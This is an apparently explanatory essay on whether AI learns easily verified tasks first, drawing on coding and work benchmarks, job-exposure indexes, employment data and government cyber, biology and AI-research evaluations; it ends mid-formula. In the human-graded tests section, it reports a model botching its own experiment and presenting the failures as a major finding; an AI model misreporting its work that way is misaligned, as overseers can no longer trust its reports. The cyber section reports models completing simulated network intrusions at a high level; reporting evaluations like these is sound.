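Automatic scores can also be too low. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after experts filtered out faulty problems from an earlier version. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. In February 2026 it stopped using the benchmark and recommended a successor.

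In the audit that Rajan cites, OpenAI found faulty tests in at least 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved every sound task but failed all the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. The best models were already close to that limit, so it was hard to tell from the slow rise in scores whether they were still getting better at programming.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, which raises scores. The two faults push scores in opposite directions and nobody knows their exact sizes, so the true level could be above or below the published one. OpenAI later found similar cases in other coding benchmarks. It explains that programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

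Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now grades the benchmark of the same name as "Flawed". Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI graded four more benchmarks in October and found three of them flawed.

### Naam's comparison with everyday work

Naam thinks that much of the difference between benchmark results and what AI does inside companies arises because benchmarks overrepresent clear-cut tasks. His ratios of METR-based to internal horizons, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, are the largest widely noticed estimates of that difference, but they need to be interpreted carefully.

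Naam's conversion of ECI scores into horizons magnifies errors, because horizons grow exponentially while the index doesn't. If the horizon doubled with every 5 points on the index, for example, a score that was 5 points too high would double his ratio.

The ratio also depends on which model the estimate comes from. The figures of 33 and 41 use the same models for both halves of the comparison. Naam gives a second pair, 133 and 177, based on an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Faisal reports an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI, which lowers the ratio from 133 to 100.

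Naam's choice of 80% success probably makes the gap look larger than it would at 50%. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours, so the company's internal 50% horizon should be between two and three hours. METR's highest figure for public models is 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different models, but it suggests a gap of about tenfold at 50% success and more than thirtyfold at 80%.

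Inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents can complete falls from more than two hours to about 15 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Agents must therefore fail at many short tasks for reasons other than length. Missing context and unclear instructions are likely reasons, and both can occur even when the result is easy to check.

Faisal reports that OpenAI itself says its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. This makes the direction of Naam's finding credible, but the ratios don't reliably measure the gap between checkable and hard-to-check work.

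### Tests that people grade

The best way to avoid the bias towards automatic scoring is to have people judge the work. Epoch AI did this with tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in October, with 11 tasks and six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

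A score of 65% is still a failure by Epoch AI's standard, because someone has to find and fix the remaining faults. In a pilot experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. People graded both kinds by the same standards, so automatic scoring can't have caused the difference. A clearly defined task isn't always easy to check, but this is some of the best evidence that models tend to master easily checked tasks first.

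No model passed the November round either, but Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about replacing the human graders with models.

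Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in that round, against 65% for Fable 5.1 in October. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's score on human-graded work rose 17 points within weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor. There were so few tasks that big changes on two or three of them could account for Fable's rise, so it is only weak evidence of fast progress.

The finding that no model met the standard also partly reflects how the tasks were selected. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If researchers remove tasks once AI masters them, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI can't do. This selection effect is the reverse of the one in popular benchmarks, and it makes hard-to-check work look more resistant to AI than it is.

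### Paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests AI on the kind of work people are paid for, such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations, with tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare an AI's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-5's work as equal or better in 38.8% of comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%.

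That is a gain of 32 points on work that no simple program can score. Over roughly the same months, the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6 points. This doesn't show that AI was improving five times as fast at the hard-to-check work, because scores on SWE-bench Verified were already close to the limit, while the first GDPval scores left plenty of room to rise. *General capability* argues that no measure of AI ability has a natural scale, so a point on one test needn't represent as much progress as a point on another.

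Results on the Remote Labor Index look very different. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, and people judge whether a client would accept the work. In early results quoted in a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' essay, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects (6 of 240) and GPT-5 on 1.7% (4 of 240).

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in nearly two-fifths of comparisons on GDPval but failed almost completely on a test of freelance projects. People graded both tests, so the grading method can't explain the difference, but the tasks differ much more. GDPval supplies the instructions and files for a self-contained piece of work, usually a document, while the freelance projects are often larger and may involve video, design or 3D models. Length, context and type of output clearly have large effects on how well AI does hard-to-check work, and a test that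 ignores them can make the gap between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work look almost any size.

The reasons for failure also support this conclusion. According to the same comment, 45.6% of the failures on the Remote Labor Index were below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Professional quality is hard to check, but a program can often detect that a file is missing or won't open. The lack of a verifier is therefore a poor explanation for a large share of these failures.

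These results come from models that are now about a year old, so they are better evidence about the tests than about current AI. In a more recent University of California, Berkeley, study, popular models scored below 25% on tasks from more than 50 industries, according to The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026). But a low average across many industries doesn't show whether the models did better on the checkable tasks than on the others.

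Researchers also disagree about which jobs to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law. Choosing fields partly for their expected usefulness is sensible for a company deciding which model to buy, but it makes the test less suitable for comparing AI's abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx overall even though it is weak at software engineering, the field that people most often cite as checkable.

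### What survives, and how to find out more

Selection and generous scoring explain much of the pattern, but probably not all of it. People who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o saw a bigger improvement in mathematics than in some writing. Epoch AI's staff, who also graded everything themselves, found a similar contrast between well-defined and open-ended work. The evidence that AI does better on easy-to-check tasks than on hard-to-check ones is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it improves faster on them is weak. Rapid early gains on GDPval even suggest that AI has improved very quickly at some hard-to-check work.

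To separate a real gap from the two biases, researchers could draw tasks at random from records of paid work before they knew how AI would perform on them. People would judge all the results, and programs would also score the checkable ones. Suppose AI passes 80% of the checkable tasks when programs score them, but people accept only 50% of the same work and 40% of the hard-to-check work. Comparing the programs' 80% with the people's 40% would suggest a gap of 40 points, but 30 of those come from generous scoring and only 10 from a real difference in how well AI does the two kinds of task.

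Comparing rates of progress also requires a common scale, and time saved is a promising one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

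The script was a checkable task, but the design would also work for a research proposal. Participants could save a draft every hour, and experts could grade the drafts without knowing which model had helped or how long each draft had taken. With 20 people per model, the writing would take 320 hours. Grading would take another 160 hours if two experts each spent 15 minutes on every draft. If Fable 5 sped up the proposal as much as the script, the sceptics would have a strong case that progress had been equally fast on both. A smaller speed-up on the proposal would be evidence of a real gap in progress between the two tasks. Researchers would still need to test the models alone, since people may supply the judgment that a model lacks.

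## Forecasts of which jobs are automated first

Verifier's law is about tasks, so to apply it to jobs, a forecaster has to score the tasks in each occupation for how easily AI could practise them, then combine the scores. The forecaster must then make a harder judgment about how much of an occupation AI must take over before employers need fewer people, and whether customers will buy more of the work if it becomes cheaper.

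### The RL Feasibility Index

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) scored 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations across the whole US economy, taken from O*NET, a government database of what workers do. The study used a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rate how feasible it would be to build an environment in which AI could learn each task by reinforcement.

The model first screened out physical work, giving zero to 43.9% of the tasks it scored. It rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, only one of which is verification. The last column of the table illustrates this with plausible scores, not taken from the study, for a payroll clerk's task of finding errors in timesheets.

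| Dimension | What a high score means | Average of tasks that passed | Timesheet task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 | 9 |
| Simulability | A computer can copy the setting cheaply | 5.6 | 9 |
| Observability | The relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 | 8 |
| Variability | Every instance is much the same | 4.4 | 7 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 | 8 |
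| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 | 8 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task without clicking through screens | 6.6 | 7 |
| Output | The task leaves something a grader can inspect | 6.6 | 9 |

The index puts the mean of the eight scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

index = (mean score − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

The timesheet task has a mean of 65 ÷ 8, or 8.125, so its index is 7.125 ÷ 9 × 100, about 79. The averages in the third column give 52, which matches the study's figure for all tasks that passed the screen.

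If nobody could agree on whether the timesheets were right, the verification score would drop from 9 to 1, but the index would fall only from 79 to 68. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task AI can verify but not simulate is no easier to train for than one it can simulate but not verify. That seems a better argument for giving a task a low index whenever any one score is very low, which an average doesn't do. The choice may not change the ranking much, because the scores tend to rise and fall together. A single common factor explains 69% of their variation. But the same model gave all eight scores in one answer, which may have made them more alike than they should be.

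An occupation's score is the average of its tasks, weighted by importance. The model also took the occupation into account when it scored each task. Preparing reports is easy to train for a statistical assistant who formats tables, and hard for a chief sustainability officer who has to weigh the views of many groups. These are the ten highest occupations and ten of the 47 that score zero:

| Highest | Index | Ten of those at zero |
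|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 76.1 | Histology technicians |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 75.5 | Dining room attendants and bartender helpers |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 75.2 | Dishwashers |
| Order clerks | 74.3 | Maids and housekeeping cleaners |
| Statistical assistants | 72.0 | Agricultural equipment operators |
| Travel agents | 71.6 | Fallers, who cut down trees |
| Tax preparers | 70.9 | Stonemasons |
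| Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks | 70.5 | Floor sanders and finishers |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 70.2 | Cement masons and concrete finishers |
| Data warehousing specialists | 70.2 | Terrazzo workers and finishers |

Much of the left-hand column is clerical work that follows fixed rules, which would also be automated early according to Karpathy's predictor for the 1980s. If data entry disappears, that will therefore be only weak evidence for verifier's law.

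Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also matched the index to 94.5 million job records from November 2025. The index rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to a peak of 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. By seniority, it rises from 37.0 at entry level to 42.9 in the middle, then falls to 34.2 for executives. These differences are modest compared with the standard deviation of 18.5 across occupations.

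### What the index adds

Older measures of exposure estimate what AI can already help with. The best known, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, rates whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. Across all occupations, the new index has a correlation of 0.912 with that measure, partly because physical jobs such as dishwasher and stonemason score low on both. The two agree much less among tasks that pass the physical screen, where the correlation falls to 0.379, or to −0.102 with a version of the older measure scored by people.

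The index therefore leads to different predictions about office work, though they may be wrong. Physicists, editors and writers score low because AI can speed up their work but their results are hard to verify or simulate. Power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers score high on the new index, because instruments quickly show whether a decision worked, but low on the old one. If ease of training determines the order of automation, AI should be able to take over the operators' tasks before the writers'. Jobs may not be lost in that order, since regulators can require human controllers however well AI learns the work.

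Some results look odd. For example, marriage and family therapists score above the median, although the scoring instructions use the outcomes of psychotherapy as an example of something experts dispute. This is probably because the median occupation scores only about 29, since physical tasks count as zero. An occupation can score above the median just by consisting mostly of conversation and paperwork.

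Two other language models scored the same tasks and produced nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.971 and 0.965. The choice of model therefore hardly affects the ranking, but the ranking could still be wrong, because the models were trained on similar text and may make the same mistakes about what a job involves. The models were also instructed to allow for methods that might plausibly arrive within five years, including better model graders, so the index already includes some expected progress on hard-to-check work.

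Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink stress that their measure of exposure isn't a forecast of job losses. Building an environment is a fixed cost, so it's worthwhile only for work that enough people do. If an environment costs $1 million and saves $500 a year per worker, it pays for itself in about a week in an occupation of 100,000 people, but takes two years in an occupation of 1,000. Low wages further weaken the case for building one, and several of the highest-scoring occupations are poorly paid.

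### Data as a by-product of work

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a mathematical account of how ease of checking could set the order. In their model, doing a task produces data, the data make AI better at the task, and firms then use AI for more of it. In the simplest version, AI's productivity at a task is

productivity = f × D^η

where D is the amount of data about the task, η is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each extra bit of data less useful than the last, and f differs between tasks. Farboodi and colleagues suggest reading f as the speed at which work on a task yields useful data. It should be high for tasks that are easy to verify or give frequent reward signals, and low for long procedures where a reward comes only at the end.

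A task with a low f can need far more data to reach the same productivity. If η is 0.5, for example, a task with a quarter of another's f needs 16 times as much. But under the formula, AI can also master a hard-to-check task first if enough data exist, as happened with translation between major languages. The formula thus combines verifier's law with the main competing view, that human data determine the order in which AI masters tasks.

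In the model, data from one task can also help AI with another. When data from a small group of tasks are useful throughout that group but much less useful for other tasks, AI takes over the group quickly while people keep doing most other work.

With a fixed stock of machines, the model predicts that automation eventually slows down. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For instance, it might fall to 50% after 5 years and 25% after 10, but not reach 12.5% until year 20. People would keep the remaining tasks, even if AI could do them, because the machines would be worth more elsewhere. These results are theoretical, and Farboodi and colleagues don't estimate f for any real occupation, so the model explains how an order could arise but doesn't predict which jobs come first.

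### Two forecasts with dates

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei forecasts that any solvable problem with all five of the properties he lists will be solved "in the next few years". If that means three years, the forecast can be checked in 2028. AI's results in mathematics and its rapid progress on ARC-AGI puzzles are some evidence for the forecast, and the trouble OpenAI's agents had with inference software is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive yet.

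Even if Wei is right, the forecast covers only part of most jobs. At least three-quarters of the tasks that passed the physical screen in the RL Feasibility Index scored 7 or less for verification, and Wei requires four other properties.

Greenblatt's forecast is more precise. In the Redwood Research essay, he expected that by the end of December 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He reasoned that an agent able to notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely, so after some point each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

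As of early December, nobody has published a measurement that could settle this, and rough estimates disagree. At METR's doubling rate, Greenblatt's March estimate of a month to several years would grow to between about seven months and two decades by the end of the year, which mostly fits the forecast. But METR's best measured horizon is 27 hours, and multiplying it by his 20-fold gap gives 540 hours, or only about three months of full-time work. Reaching even two years would require a gap of nearly 150-fold. He considers a gap of well over 100-fold plausible, so the forecast could still be right, but there is little evidence for it.

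Nobody has directly measured the horizon at 90% success either, but the steep drop in OpenAI's internal horizon between 50% and 80% makes his forecast of hours or days believable. This may be the more important forecast for employers, because a company can't leave a year-long project to an agent that fails half the time unless someone is there to catch the failures.

### What happened to software jobs

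Software development is the best test of the job forecast because it is the largest profession whose work is this easy to check. Computer and mathematical occupations also have the highest average score of any group in the RL Feasibility Index, at 56.1.

Employment growth in programming has slowed, but employment has not collapsed. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto tracked US occupations in which programming is an important skill. Employment in these occupations had been growing by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and has since grown by about 1%. Part of the slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ programmers, so the economists calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. Actual growth was still about 3 percentage points a year slower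 than in that calculation, which adds up to roughly 9% fewer jobs over three years.

The timing makes AI a less certain cause. The slowdown began well before coding agents could do much, and Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job site, reports that entry-level postings in general have been falling since 2022.

Other figures also show that the profession is still growing. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly up. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, found that the number of developers was still rising even though output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 3.9% in the two decades before. For both to rise, software sales, adjusted for prices, had to grow by more than 6% a year.

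US software job postings have even recovered a little. In mid-2026, Indeed Hiring Lab counted almost 15% more of them than in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, while postings overall fell by 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, and senior roles accounted for 71% of the past year's increase.

Young people have done much worse. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall in employment among young US developers, and Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) describes a difficult job market for new graduates, especially in software.

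The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses. But from November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. So young people's employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

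The gap remains when the researchers exclude computer occupations, so it isn't limited to software. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, so they don't claim that AI caused all of it. They suggest that AI may be taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners. They also suggest that AI replaces written knowledge of the kind taught at university, while experienced staff rely on knowledge that nobody has recorded. This second explanation is about the availability of human data rather than ease of verification, and the payroll figures can't distinguish between the two.

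These figures also cannot test the index's finding that exposure peaks in mid-career, because the index gives every position in an occupation the same score. A new graduate and a chief engineer in the same occupation therefore count as equally exposed.

Demand for different jobs within technology companies fits the forecast poorly. Rachitsky (2026) reports in *State of the tech job market* that by November demand had stalled for engineers, was rising for product managers, and was at a record low for designers. Taste in design is hard to check, so verifier's law predicts less risk to designers' jobs than to engineers'. Product managers, who decide what a company should build, fit the law better. Companies may be cutting designers for reasons unrelated to AI, but the same is true of engineers.

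### Why engineers remain

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) that better AI alone won't bring mass layoffs. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has taken over much of the building, but the rest of the work requires people who understand the code, the business and its customers.

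Studies done before coding agents existed found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI made coding instant, a developer at the low end would get only 10% more done, while one at the high end would get about 2.6 times as much done. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. Output would rise by roughly that much if coding took up a quarter of the job and became eight times as fast.

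They also doubt companies that blame layoffs on AI. New York State asks employers who announce mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. However, companies have reasons not to report AI as a cause, and those that just stop hiring don't have to fill in the form.

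Accountability is a reason to keep some engineers, but it doesn't determine how many. If one engineer can answer for work that used to take five, accountability protects one job in five unless customers want far more software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect they will, because people have always bought more software as it got cheaper. So far this has roughly held. But the faster AI raises output per engineer, the faster demand has to grow to keep the same number employed.

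Their claim that people will keep doing the two outer parts of the work as AI improves is also more of a prediction than a finding. They expect that when AI learns to make one kind of decision, people will move on to more complicated ones, and that laws and professional norms can keep people responsible for the result. Both seem plausible for the next few years, but neither follows from the employment figures.

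### Specifying and checking

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, engineers will spend more of their time telling AI what to make and checking the results. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the lifting. In one collection of records from programmers using agents, 19% of requests were for help understanding existing code and 13% were for new code. The programmers kept only 44% of the code the agents wrote. They had volunteered their records, so they may not be typical.

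Checking takes up a lot of time in software development, even though software is supposed to be easy to check, because automatic checks handle only the easy part of a review and leave the slow and disputable part to people. METR's study of maintainers showed that code that passes its tests often isn't good enough to use. Tests also don't show whether customers wanted the feature at all.

Specifying a task can be quick when the goal is clear. Greenblatt expects agents on a very large project to benefit greatly from about 15 minutes of a person's advice a day, because the agents make mistakes that are obvious to someone who remembers the overall aim. At that rate, one person could supervise dozens of projects.

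Some AI research tasks are much easier to check than others. Greenblatt thinks agents can readily write a faster version of an experiment from a precise description, since they can check its results against a slow version known to be correct. Much other research at AI companies needs expensive experiments to check, or good judgment to choose and interpret them. He therefore expects that AI that excelled only at easily checked software would speed up the research moderately, until the companies reached the parts it couldn't do. He puts the chance of AI taking over the whole job by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%.

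## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Governments test AI for skills that could help someone cause serious harm, and verifier's law suggests that the skills that are easiest to check should appear first. A computer can confirm at once that a program has broken into a test system, so AI should get good at hacking early and fast. Biology should come later, because finding out whether a design works may take weeks in a laboratory. Persuasion should also lag, since only people's reactions show whether it worked. Some experts also worry about AI doing AI research, because it could speed up its own development faster than people can make it safe. Some parts of that research are easier to check than others, so AI should improve at them at different speeds.

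### Breaking into networks

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading AI models, describes its results from April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test, The Last Ones, is a simulated network where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack by itself, which would take people an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercises at that level before April 2025.

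Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version of the same model also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished a range by then. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the Institute concluded that the gains weren't limited to one family of models.

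The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which two OpenAI models solved the first time the Institute used it. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, this range had strong security controls and no planted way in.

| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
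| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

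Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the Institute hadn't seen in its cyber ranges before.

Some test conditions made the attack easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the Institute intended. But the models had no internet access, and the Institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

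The absence of defenders matters for the forecast as well as the test's realism. An intruder knows immediately when it has broken into a system, but may not know whether anyone has noticed. Staying hidden therefore gives a much weaker learning signal than breaking in. Verifier's law predicts that AI will learn to break in before it learns to stay hidden, but Zero Energy didn't test this prediction.

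Easy checking also can't fully explain the success. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had required waiting 15.4 hours for an attack to finish, training would have taken about 18 years. The models probably learned much of what they needed from shorter tasks and from text. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt attributes AI's skill at hacking partly to its extensive specialist knowledge.

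Tests on real products show more uneven progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%, but neither model solved any in the top tier. All the challenges had concrete goals, so something other than unclear goals must make the top tier difficult.

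### Finding flaws and fixing them

The number of publicly recorded software vulnerabilities for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the total number of flaws has doubled. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. They may also exploit some of this year's flaws later.

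Still, the rise is far from a catastrophe. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview describes sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch hadn't caused a disaster. That is a fair argument against assuming that ability quickly leads to damage, because damage also depends on attackers' access, aims and fear of being caught, but it provides little evidence about how fast the ability is growing.

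Fixes for software flaws have lagged behind discoveries. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a fix (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

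Verifier's law is a plausible explanation for the backlog. An input that makes a program misbehave is often enough to prove a flaw. A fix is harder to check because it has to remove the flaw without breaking anything users rely on, and a maintainer also has to accept it. But many maintainers are short of time and some reports are recent, so the backlog would probably exist even if fixes were easy to check.

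### Cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so updating a faulty program won't remove them. They don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

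The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but US agencies were less consistent on December 2. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. Both could be true if the danger is not immediate or affects only particular systems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

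This is not a clear success for verifier's law, because some cryptographic weaknesses are hard to verify. Anyone can test a stolen key by using it to read a message, but a weakness may be real and still too small to demonstrate in this way. Suppose the best known attack on a code takes 2^128 steps and somebody finds one that takes 2^100. The new attack is 268 million times faster, but a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. Experts would have to check the mathematical argument or try the method on a smaller version of the code.

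Anthropic and OpenAI have not named any algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell what kind of weakness they found or how the models checked it. The discovery shows that AI can do original work in cryptography, but it is weak evidence about why AI can do it.

### Biology

Much of biology is slow to check because cells take time to grow, and buying more chips doesn't make them grow faster.

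OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how the company asked its general-purpose models to design new proteins that would attach to chosen targets, work that biologists usually give to specialized AI systems. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

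At that rate, 61% of groups of eight designs would contain at least one success. The pass rate is therefore high enough for reinforcement learning, but laboratory work would slow it down. Specialized models helped supply sequences and choose which designs to test, so they acted as a quick but imperfect check. Better programs for predicting how proteins behave could make parts of biology easy to check, just as simulators did for walking robots. But binding to a target is only an early step towards a useful medicine, and later steps such as testing for side effects are much harder to simulate.

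Official assessments of misuse concentrate on whether AI could give a person with little training the knowledge to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts wrote with the backing of many governments, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule this out doesn't establish that the models could do it. Nobody can ethically test this directly, so evaluators rely on tests of knowledge, harmless laboratory work and expert judgment.

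The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that leading models gave better advice than PhD-level experts on fixing problems with laboratory experiments. The knowledge behind this advice comes largely from text. Scientists have written a great deal about what goes wrong and why, and a model can learn this without doing an experiment. A prediction based on verifier's law that all biological risks would come late would have overlooked this capability.

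### AI research itself

Greenblatt breaks AI research down by how easy and cheap the results are to check. The table summarizes his view:

| Part of AI research | Easy and cheap to check? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of a precisely described experiment | Yes | An agent can compare it with a slow version on a small scale |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes | The requirements are clear |
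| Testing prompts and the software around a model | Often | Some of these experiments have a good, cheap benchmark |
| Building training environments | Unclear | It is hard to tell whether an environment is sound, or how much harm flawed ones do |
| Speeding up full-scale training runs | Mostly no | Confirming that nothing has gone wrong takes expensive experiments |
| Choosing ideas and interpreting results | No | Both need judgment |

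According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's November estimate for Anthropic, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, is well above that. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR reached it. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

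Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it's unclear how far the result applies to messier work. The acceleration is best documented on easily verified tasks, as verifier's law predicts, but it is also easiest to measure on those tasks.

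Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks the figure implies an enormous speedup for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more training compute. If better algorithms alone are to double the overall pace, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

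speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

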